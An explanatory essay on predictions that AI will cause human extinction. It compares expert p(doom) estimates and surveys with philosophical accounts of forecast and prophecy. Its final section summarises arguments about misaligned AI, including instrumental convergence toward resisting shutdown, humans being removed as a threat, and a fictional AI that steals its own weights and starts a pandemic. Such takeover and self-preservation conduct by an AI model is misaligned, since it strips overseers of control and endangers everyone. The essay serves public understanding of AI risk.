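# Near-certain predictions of human extinction from AI: forecast or prophecy?

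## Who says AI will almost certainly kill everyone?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster for humanity. The worry is mostly about systems that do not exist yet, such as superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, including scientific and military work. The leading AI companies say they want to build machines that can do anything a human can do, and progress has no obvious reason to stop at exactly that level.

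AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback, rather than writing in their goals line by line, and then test the result. Slightly wrong goals in a chatbot are a nuisance, but pessimists think a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals too skillfully for humans to stop it, and humans might not survive.

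The half-joking term p(doom) refers to a person's credence (the probability they give to a claim) that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most researchers who take the risk seriously hold moderate credences, roughly between 1% and 50%. A much smaller group holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, extinction is about 95% likely or more. Journalists have responded to this near-certain claim by writing of prophets and preachers. Whether the people who make it are forecasting at all depends largely on what exactly they claim.

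### The near-certain claim

The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Kevin Roose of The New York Times writes in his 2025 profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5%. The figure comes from a conversation, and Roose doesn't say what period it covers.

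In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that makes the case they had made to AI insiders for years. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding anything like today's, every human being will die, and they conclude that development has to stop.

MIRI's own statement of its position, *The Problem* (2024), is more guarded. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It also describes the laboratories' work as "likely to cause human extinction", and adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. It gives no probability for either phrase. "Likely" could mean anything above even odds, so the document alone doesn't convey the 99.5% that the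 institute's founder has talked of.

The book's thesis and Roose's figure are also different claims. The thesis is conditional: it concerns what follows if someone builds superintelligence. The 99.5% has no "if" in it. Supposing that AI could wipe out humanity only by way of superintelligence, the two are related by a simple product:

P(extinction) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(extinction, if someone builds it)

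A reader who is 99% confident in the book's thesis, but thinks governments have an even chance of permanently preventing superintelligence, has a p(doom) of about 50%. An unconditional p(doom) of 99.5% requires at least 99.5% confidence both that superintelligence will be built and that it will kill everyone if it is. Yudkowsky may have meant that, or he may equally have assumed that superintelligence will be built, as people do in conversation.

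Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has given one figure slightly below Yudkowsky's and another above it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a 2024 post in which Yampolskiy put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives his figure as 99.99%. The first figure leaves humanity a 1 in 100 chance, while the second leaves 1 in 10,000.

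The book won praise from people who did not express the same confidence. Among the endorsements in MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, praises "a thought-provoking scenario" and the exploration of "these possibilities". Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommends the book for "the basic case" for why many people find superintelligence uniquely risky. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% could agree with either statement. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype, was warmer and called it the definitive book on its subject. Publishers choose blurbs for their praise, and the press was cooler. Roose's profile presents Yudkowsky as Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher.

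### Moderate credences

Most of the public first encountered p(doom) a year later, through a much lower estimate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". CBS News reported his remark under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

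Writers soon cited other figures alongside Hubinger's, and Scribner listed several. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) added two high ones from AI researchers. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) cited figures from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quoted the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

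| Who | Credence | Outcome | Period or condition | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | September 2026, Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | human extinction | none given | cited October 2026, Klainerman |
| Scott Alexander | one in five to one in three | human extinction | none given | cited November 2026, Pinker |
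| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | a "catastrophic outcome" | none given | cited September 2026, Scribner |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", undefined | none given | cited September 2026, Scribner |
| Buck Shlegeris | "maybe 20%" | death, enslavement or upheaval that ends normal life | one year | November 2026, Wennerberg |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | "doom", undefined | none given | August 2026, Scribner |
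| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | September 2026, CBS News |

The percentages in the second column can't be used to rank these people by pessimism because, as the other columns show, they refer to different outcomes. Shlegeris's 20% covers a major war that AI sets off, which most of humanity might survive, while Hubinger's 10% covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is for a catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, warned in the same month of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Loss of control is another distinct outcome, and Christiano's warning didn't include a probability.

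A person's p(doom) can vary widely depending on whether "doom" means AI takeover or human extinction. In an online discussion in 2026, Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with his fellow researcher Ryan Greenblatt that literal extinction would be about 25% likely after a takeover. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of extinction by that route, so a journalist could accurately report Shlegeris's p(doom) as either 35% or 9%.

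Differences in time period also make the figures hard to compare. A risk of 10% per decade, if it stayed constant, would come to 65% over a century (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power), so Hubinger's figure is not obviously lower than Irving's 50%, which has no end date. Periods can also change when a figure is repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four and makes the implied yearly risk about two and a half times as high. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation or a slowdown, so we cannot compare it with the other figures without knowing how likely Williams thinks that world is.

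The estimates are rough as well as mismatched. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, agrees, but considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

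### What surveys of experts found

A survey at least puts the same words to many people. The largest with published extinction estimates dates from the autumn of 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave different wordings to different respondents, chosen at random:

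| What would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Respondents who read the narrower question in the last row gave twice the median for the broader one. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Presumably the mention of lost control made respondents think of a story, and they gave higher answers as a result. The means are far above the medians because a minority, though not a large one, gave very high answers. On a further question, about extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)" once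 machines outperform humans at every task, only one respondent in ten gave 25% or more.

Critics thought even the 5% figure was too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean towards an alarmist view. Grace and colleagues got responses from only 15% of the people they contacted, and they warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They also cite a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on college graduates that gives reason to doubt such figures. Graduates asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%, while others, who answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events, gave a figure about 750,000 times smaller.

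The same institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) estimated the risk that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Excluding the few answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%, and even that upper end is far below 95%.

Newer surveys put different questions to different groups, so their results vary. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on more than 4,000 researchers' answers to an open question about what worried them most, and concludes that existential threat was not their main concern. This is compatible with a median of 5%, since a researcher can give extinction a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about disinformation. Scribner reproduces results from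 a survey in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual. The experts put the probability of such harm at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information. Neither figure is a p(doom), though either could be misreported as one.

People brought together by concern about AI give higher numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. In February 2026, 59 people attending a private summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. One respondent put the chance of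 extinction itself below 10% and thought most of the danger was disempowerment.

An audience at Harvard gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 40% to 60% before the event, on a question adapted from one that drew 5% from AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023, but the simplest explanation is that people who fear AI are more likely to attend events about it. Near-certainty is therefore rare even among audiences worried about AI.

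### Why experts disagree

Severin Field tried to explain the spread with a survey. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and the ratings fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

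The tool camp was less familiar with the safety literature. A basic idea in that literature is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with quite different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

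Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from considered disagreement. That may be so, but fear of AI could also lead people to read about it. The correlations are modest, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The worried respondents also knew somewhat less about practical machine learning than the sceptics did.

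In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a vivid account of AI in the near future and an ordinary news story that did not mention extinction. Respondents' opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. Five minutes of reading is a weak intervention, but the result gives little reason to think that one good explanation would alarm sceptics.

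Field's two camps help to explain why LeCun and Hubinger disagree. They are less helpful in explaining the gap between Hubinger and Yudkowsky, who both expect AI to act as an agent that humans may fail to control. Hubinger's estimate implies a chance of survival of "up to 90%", while Yudkowsky's implies 0.5%.

The comparison is rough, because Hubinger's figure covers only ten years and Yudkowsky's has no end date. Still, both picture the same kind of machine, so something else must explain a gap that large.

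### One label for two views

Public debate tends to overlook the difference between thinking AI might kill everyone and being almost certain it will. Wennerberg's essay uses the heading "AI prophets of doom" for Hubinger, whose estimate is 10%, and Shlegeris, whose estimate is 20%, along with protesters whose posters say AI *will* kill us all. The New York Times had used almost the same phrase for Yudkowsky, whose estimate is 99.5%.

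Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander had a more careful exchange in the autumn of 2026. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has long doubted that AI threatens extinction. Alexander, irritated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and set out his objections in an open letter in September. Alexander replied in October, and Pinker answered at length in November.

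One of Pinker's objections to what he calls "doomer scenarios" is that they treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he doesn't need the theory Pinker criticizes. He argues that later models are more intelligent than earlier ones in the ordinary sense of the word, that they have overcome failures Pinker once thought would persist, and that nobody has a good reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of the human level.

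If Alexander is right on this point, superintelligence is coming, but it doesn't follow that it will kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of that at 25% and someone who puts it at 99% can both accept Alexander's whole reply. They disagree about how hard it is to give such a machine the right goals, which the argument over intelligence doesn't address.

Pinker's November essay does report Alexander's actual numbers, one in five to one in three. But Pinker introduces them as proof that a "forecast of an AI doomsday" is more than a thought experiment. They come right after a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. The essay's subtitle refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", and Pinker puts Alexander on the side of doom. Yet by Alexander's own figures humanity will probably survive, and in the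 post that Pinker links for the one-in-three figure, Alexander explains why he is *not* as much of a doomer as some.

Pinker has some excuse. To someone who thinks the risk is negligible, 25% and 99% are both wild overestimates, and they rest on many of the same premises. A 25% chance of human extinction would also justify drastic measures, quite possibly the same ones. But an objection can refute one view without refuting the other. A critic can refute the near-certain claim just by showing that humanity has a reasonable chance of survival, which Alexander already believes. It is much harder to show that extinction is unlikely, as a critic would have to do to refute Alexander.

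## What separates a forecast from a prophecy?

A forecast is a statement about the future that rests on stated reasons and carries a probability. Its author can revise it, and other people can score it afterwards. A prophecy is an announcement of the future made on special authority, such as a revelation, and it usually comes with a demand on the hearer. High confidence isn't enough to make a prediction a prophecy. Astronomers predict eclipses decades ahead with almost complete confidence, so the 99.5% that Yudkowsky once gave a reporter can't alone make him look like a prophet. Many predictions have features of both, and the writers who have tried hardest to separate the two disagree about where the line falls.

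### Predictions with an "if" in them

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, also began with the eclipse. His target was historicism, the belief that "the story of mankind has a plot" and that working it out reveals the future. Marxism was his chief example, though he traced the belief back to Plato and earlier. In his account, historicists argue that because people can predict eclipses, a social scientist in 1780 who knew half as much about society as the Babylonians knew about the sky should have been able to predict the French Revolution.

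Popper objects that predictions of eclipses are untypical even of natural science. Most scientific predictions are conditional forecasts, of the form "if A happens, B will follow". For example, if the water in a kettle gets hot enough, it will boil. Economists can similarly predict that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders. Neither prediction implies that anyone will heat the kettle or control the prices.

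A scientist can sometimes drop the "if" by adding a premise. Popper's example is a doctor who reasons as follows:

1. If a patient has scarlet fever, a certain kind of rash will follow.
2. This patient has scarlet fever.
3. So this patient will develop the rash.

Someone who dreamed about the rash could make the same prediction and might be right, but would have nothing to support it. Popper therefore cares about how the predictor arrived at the unconditional statement. He will call even a good one a prophecy, and says elsewhere in the book that prophecy "need not be unscientific", since astronomers do it.

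The second premise is harder to establish over long periods, because the predictor has to know that the right conditions will hold until the predicted event. Popper thinks this is possible only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system qualifies because empty space protects it from interference and its motions repeat under conditions that hardly change. The life cycles of plants and animals come close, if we ignore their slow evolution. Human society doesn't qualify, because the most striking developments in history have no precedent. A historian may foresee a new tyranny to a limited extent, since tyrannies arise in somewhat similar ways.

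Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and no scientist can work out today what science will discover only tomorrow, since that would amount to discovering it today. Pointing to a trend, such as technical progress, does not solve the problem. Unlike a law of nature, which holds everywhere, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so anyone who extends a trend into the future has to explain why those conditions will last.

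In a 1957 preface, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, Popper says that this argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may affect them. The future of AI depends on new knowledge more than almost anything else does, so the argument still applies to predictions about it, including optimistic ones, which also require knowing what researchers will discover. But it has much less force against someone who spreads their credence over several outcomes, because they already admit that the future is open.

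A forecast also needs more than an "if". "If a comet appears, the king will die" is conditional but worthless. Popper's examples of respectable predictions rest on regularities that people have tested many times. He thought the most useful ones often take the form of warnings about what nobody can do, and he restated the second law of thermodynamics as "You cannot build a machine which is 100 per cent efficient". Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, that you cannot build superintelligence with anything like present methods and survive, has much the same form. But engineers had long tried and failed to build such machines, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Support for the thesis therefore has to come from something other than repeated trials.

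### What happens when the date passes

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck was interested in how people live with predictions more than in the logic of them. In *Futures Past*, he describes how, between about 1500 and 1800, Europeans went from waiting for the end of the world to calculating what other governments would do next.

Martin Luther often said that the end would come the following year, or even that same year. When an Ottoman army besieged Vienna in 1529, it seemed to fulfil the old prediction that the people of Gog would break loose before the Judgment. Luther said that if the Christians fought the Turks off, this would fulfil a prophecy of Daniel's, and the Judgment would be imminent. The Roman Church had been more careful, teaching that the end was coming but leaving the date open, and suppressing visionaries who announced futures of their own. In Koselleck's view, the expectation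 that the end might come at any time held the Church together, but tying it to particular people and events tended to break the Church apart.

The alternative, which Koselleck calls prognosis, developed in the Italian states and later in courts across Europe. Statesmen began to treat the future as a limited number of possibilities, some more probable than others. They also knew their reasoning was fragile. The Florentine writer Francesco Guicciardini warned that when each prediction in a long chain depends on the one before, "the whole construction collapses if only one is false".

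A forecast can also change the future it describes. Frederick the Great of Prussia feared Austrian revenge in the short run and Russian power in the long run. By 1770 it looked as if Russia would annex Romania, Austria would fight to prevent this, and Frederick, as Russia's ally, would have to join in. He learned before the Russians did that Austria was reluctant to fight, and used this knowledge to steer all three powers into dividing up parts of Poland instead. The war never came, but Frederick's fear of it was not necessarily mistaken, since he had acted to prevent it.

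Koselleck contrasts prophecy and prognosis most sharply by what happens when they fail. The apocalyptic prophet treats events as symbols of something already known. If the predicted date passes, the prophet sets another, and each disappointment makes fulfilment seem more certain. A statesman whose prognosis fails can't repeat the mistake, because it depended on circumstances that no longer exist.

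This describes a certain kind of believer well, but it fits Koselleck's own history only in part. Over several generations, scholars moved the end far into the future instead of announcing it for next year with growing confidence. Luther's colleague Melanchthon expected the final epoch to start fading two thousand years after the birth of Christ, and the French jurist Jean Bodin thought the world might last for a cycle of 50,000 years. Many people also learned from a century of religious wars that failed to bring on the Judgment, and stopped seeing such wars as a sign of it.

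Koselleck reports that there were many predictions of the French Revolution, although Popper thought it absurd to expect anyone in 1780 to predict it as astronomers predict eclipses. Koselleck quotes one that Denis Diderot wrote in 1774. Diderot described an oppressed people who rise up, cry for freedom without knowing how to secure it, and split into royalists and antiroyalists, until one man takes power with their consent. He wrote that no one knew what would come after that.

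Historians remember successful predictions better than failed ones, so Diderot's success is weaker evidence than it seems. He also gave no date, and he drew on ancient writers who had seen republics fall to tyrants, which is the sort of limited repetition that Popper allows. Koselleck's account is closer to Popper's than it first appears. Koselleck explains that European statesmen could calculate so well because their world was small and fairly static, with few rulers and armies of known size. This made the courts a rough human equivalent of Popper's solar system. Even then, David Hume thought a politician could see a few years ahead at most. Prognosis worked less well as the system opened up.

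The philosophy of progress that followed mixed forecast with prophecy. In 1793 Robespierre told the French that the progress of reason had prepared their revolution and that their duty was now to speed it up. He needed no sacred text to be certain where history was going. A prediction can therefore be entirely secular and still contain a good deal of prophecy.

### Prophets who leave a choice

In *Prophecy, apocalyptic, and the historical hour*, Martin Buber (1957) contrasted prophets who hope to be wrong with apocalyptic writers. The prophet speaks to people who can still choose, and what happens depends partly on how they respond. The apocalyptic writer believes the end is already fixed.

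Jeremiah is a good example of a prophet in Buber's sense. In the book of Jeremiah, God sends him to watch a potter rework a spoiled vessel, and explains that a nation condemned to destruction can still escape it by turning from evil. If the people listen, the disaster Jeremiah announces won't happen, and he will have succeeded.

Buber applied the same contrast to politics. According to *Between Prophecy and Apocalypse*, an article on Buber and Walter Benjamin, he saw prophecy in socialists who set up voluntary communities, because they relied on people's own efforts to redeem the world. He saw apocalypse in Marxism, because it relied on grand historical tendencies and gave revolutionaries a preordained part. Friedrich Engels had already divided socialists this way, calling his own side scientific and the other utopian. Buber favored the utopians, partly because small communities do less damage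 when they fail.

Popper and Buber both criticize Marxism for making unconditional predictions, but they describe the fault in opposite terms. Popper says that Marxist predictions resemble those of the Old Testament more than those of physics. For Buber, the Old Testament prophets made conditional predictions, warning of what would happen unless people changed course. The clash shows that whether an outcome depends on what people do is a separate question from whether a prediction rests on reasons that others can check.

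| | Rests on reasons others can check | Rests on special authority |
|---|---|---|
| People can still prevent the outcome | A boiler will explode unless someone lowers the pressure | Jeremiah's warning |
| Nobody can prevent the outcome | An eclipse | A fixed date for the Last Judgment |

Popper cares mostly about the columns and Buber about the rows. Only the bottom right-hand cell is apocalyptic prediction in the full sense, the announcement of a fixed and usually near end of the present world. Jeremiah's warning is a prophecy because he delivers it on God's authority, but it isn't apocalyptic. Some conditional predictions aren't warnings in Buber's sense. For example, "If the Sun expands far enough, the Earth will burn" is conditional but leaves the hearer no choice.

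### Apocalypse, extinction and providence

The question of whether the end is fixed reflects an older disagreement about history, between providence, the idea that a purpose or power steers history to a set end, and contingency, the idea that nothing guarantees its outcome. Religious predictions of the end normally assume providence, but it isn't obvious that predictions of human extinction from AI do.

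Thomas Moynihan argues in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that extinction and apocalypse are almost opposites. He has also written a history of the idea of human extinction, which he considers a distinctly modern idea. An apocalypse such as the Last Judgment completes a moral order. It may be terrible for the damned, but it rights wrongs and gives everything before it a point. Extinction, which Moynihan calls "the ending of sense", instead stops all valuing. The beings who cared about good and evil disappear, and the physical universe carries on with no tendency of its own to bring about anything they valued.

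An apocalypse differs from an extinction in serving a purpose, not in the number of deaths. Moynihan gives the example of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that intelligence had been rising unstoppably throughout the history of the universe. He thought technological civilization was building a kind of planetary brain, whose arrival would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". This is an apocalypse, and an optimistic one, because the process that human beings had served would reach its goal even though they would be gone. Someone who expects an indifferent machine to kill everyone for no purpose that matters expects an extinction.

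Moynihan's distinction is a reply to critics who think that predicting human extinction is just predicting the Apocalypse without God, but not to critics who worry about the manner of the prediction. A person could announce a pointless extinction the way Luther announced the Judgment, expecting it next year and treating every event as a sign of it. An end can also be fixed without providence. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable eventually, but they don't think this serves any purpose. Conversely, someone who believes in providence need not think that human action is futile.

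A Catholic priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University defends this last point in *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*. Christians who trust God with their lives still know that good choices help people live longer, and the priest thinks they should view the survival of the species the same way. Until nuclear weapons were invented, no generation could do much to endanger humanity, so trust was enough.

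The priest draws on work by Christopher Hays and colleagues, who argue that God guarantees the ending, but that its timing is unfixed as well as unknown and depends partly on what people do. Early Christian writers give this view some support. Justin Martyr thought that God was delaying the destruction of the world because of the Christians in it, and Tertullian prayed for the end to be put off.

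The priest also argues that humanity might waste its vocation by destroying itself, as a young person can waste theirs, and that Christians have no right to presume that Christ would return at that moment to ensure that human history ended as planned. A reader objects in a comment under the article that the creeds say Christ will judge the living and the dead, so some people must still be alive when he comes. The reader adds that a providence that allowed the species to die out would hardly be providence.

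Providence can leave room for human agency. Even if God has promised that humanity will survive until the end, people may still influence when the end comes and how much they suffer before it. Such a promise is a strong objection to the further claim that providence leaves room for human extinction. That question is harder, and believers disagree about it.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five questions to ask anyone who predicts the end of the world. A weather forecast and a prediction like Luther's are easy cases that illustrate the answers.

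| Test | "There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" | "The Last Judgment will come next year" |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the confidence come from? | Measurements, physical models and a record of past forecasts | Scripture, and events that the believer takes for signs |
| Is the outcome fixed? | It is uncertain, though nobody can prevent it | It is certain, and nobody can prevent it |
| How does the speaker arrive at the date? | From how far ahead the models are reliable | From a sacred text, or a sense that the signs are multiplying |
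| Can evidence change the claim? | Yes, within hours | Hardly; a missed date leads to a new one |
| What does the speaker want the hearer to do? | Perhaps carry an umbrella | Repent |

No single answer is enough to show that someone is prophesying, partly because it is easy to confuse how likely an outcome is with whether it can be prevented. Tomorrow's rain is uncertain, but nobody can prevent it. The explosion of an overheated boiler may be nearly certain if nobody acts, yet easy to prevent. Buber's apocalyptic writer thinks the end can't be prevented, but someone who gives extinction a high probability may not think so.

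A date can even be to a predictor's credit. Popper held that a theory has more content the more it risks refutation, and a prediction with a deadline can be refuted, unlike "the end is near." But some dates come from unreliable sources. Koselleck mentions a papal prophecy of 1595, attributed to Malachias, that listed the popes still to come. Multiplying their number by the average length of a pope's reign put the end of time in 1992 at the earliest. The arithmetic was reasonable, but nobody had any good reason to believe the list.

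On evidence, probability theory supplies a simple rule. Suppose that some sign S may or may not appear. A person's present credence in a claim must then equal the average of the credences they would have after each result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(claim) = P(S) × P(claim, given S) + P(no S) × P(claim, given no S)

A forecaster should be able to name, in advance, some result that would count against the forecast. If seeing a sign would make a prediction more likely to be true, then not seeing it has to make the prediction less likely. Luther's followers could fairly count a Turkish defeat as a sign of the end only if a Turkish victory would have made them less sure the end was coming. Popper similarly complained that Marxist dialectic was elastic enough to explain whatever happened.

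A forecast can include a demand. Officials who forecast a hurricane tell people to leave their homes, and would be negligent if they didn't. But the demand should be consistent with the rest of the prediction. Popper's historicists believe the revolution will come whatever anyone does, so the only political task they can consistently propose is easing what Marx called its birth pangs. Someone who asks governments to prevent a disaster is treating it as preventable, however fatalistic they sound. Larger demands also need better grounds, since an evacuation costs far more than an umbrella.

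Confidence is the hardest thing to judge. Most people can't check a weather model, so they trust the forecaster much as a congregation trusts a preacher. But outsiders can check the forecaster's record for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can build such a record for the Last Judgment or for human extinction, since extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to check the prediction. Anyone who is almost certain of extinction must therefore rely on an argument rather than a record.

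## How does the argument reach near-certainty?

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has four main steps:

1. Developers grow AIs by training them and don't design them piece by piece, so nobody understands in detail how they work.
2. Training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intended.
3. Almost any other goal, if an agent far more capable than humans pursues it, leaves no room for humans.
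4. Humans can't learn from the first failure, because it kills them.

Many people who assign a moderate probability to extinction from AI accept a weak version of every step in the argument. They think that training might produce the wrong goals, that an AI with the wrong goals might take over, and that people might not get a second chance. The argument reaches near-certainty only if each of these steps is nearly certain.

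### From training to extinction

The first and least controversial step in the argument is that engineers can build a language model without understanding why it behaves as it does. Kraus (2025) describes the process in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, and a fairly simple algorithm adjusts them over several months while processing trillions of words. The final numbers, or weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behavior.

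They also expect advanced AIs to have goals, in the modest sense that a chess program "wants" to win. The program protects its queen and sets traps because doing so helps it win. Systems that steer towards an outcome succeed more often, so training that rewards success will tend to produce them.

The second step concerns where they steer. Natural selection favored organisms that left many descendants, but it didn't make humans want as many descendants as possible. It gave them tastes that used to go along with having descendants, and people now satisfy those tastes with ice cream and contraception. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI who has defended the book, quotes a simpler example from its online supplement, in which an AI that has learned to paint a barn red may not care about red barns. It might instead prefer smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks, all of which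 lead to a red barn during training. The difference would show only later, when the AI had other ways to get what it preferred.

Yudkowsky gave a more technical reason in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) He argues that training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal can behave well in every test, so training has nothing to correct. He concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behavior will. He doesn't think human feedback solves this, because people make predictable mistakes when they judge an AI's answers, and an AI that was perfect at earning their approval would exploit those mistakes.

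The third step depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody around who can switch the AI off. Humans use resources and could build a rival AI, so the AI could find it worthwhile to remove them even if it didn't hate them. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that it would be able to. They compare the conflict to one between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army.

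In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the danger to the fourth step, the need to succeed on the "first critical try". Engineers usually learn from their mistakes, and they can safely do this with weak AIs. Once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, a serious mistake leaves nobody to try again. Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. If researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, and with a century of unlimited retries they could write the textbook themselves.

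He would accept a powerful AI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks humanity is not on course to achieve even that.

### An easy call

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people. According to Harms, they call their title thesis "an easy call" but consider it hard to predict whether humanity will build superintelligence soon. Chess shows how an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. A beginner playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can safely predict losing but can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could predict every move would play as well as Stockfish.

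So it isn't a serious objection that the book can't describe the catastrophe in detail. Three of its chapters tell a story about an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. If one of Sable's methods wouldn't work, a real superintelligence could try another.

However, an endpoint is easy to predict only if most paths lead to it. People can predict that a beginner will lose to Stockfish because the rules of chess are fixed and beginners have lost many games. Critics of the book mostly argue that the path matters with AI. The outcome may depend on what researchers learn from weaker systems, how governments react to accidents and how many advanced AIs exist at once. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument that most paths lead to extinction.

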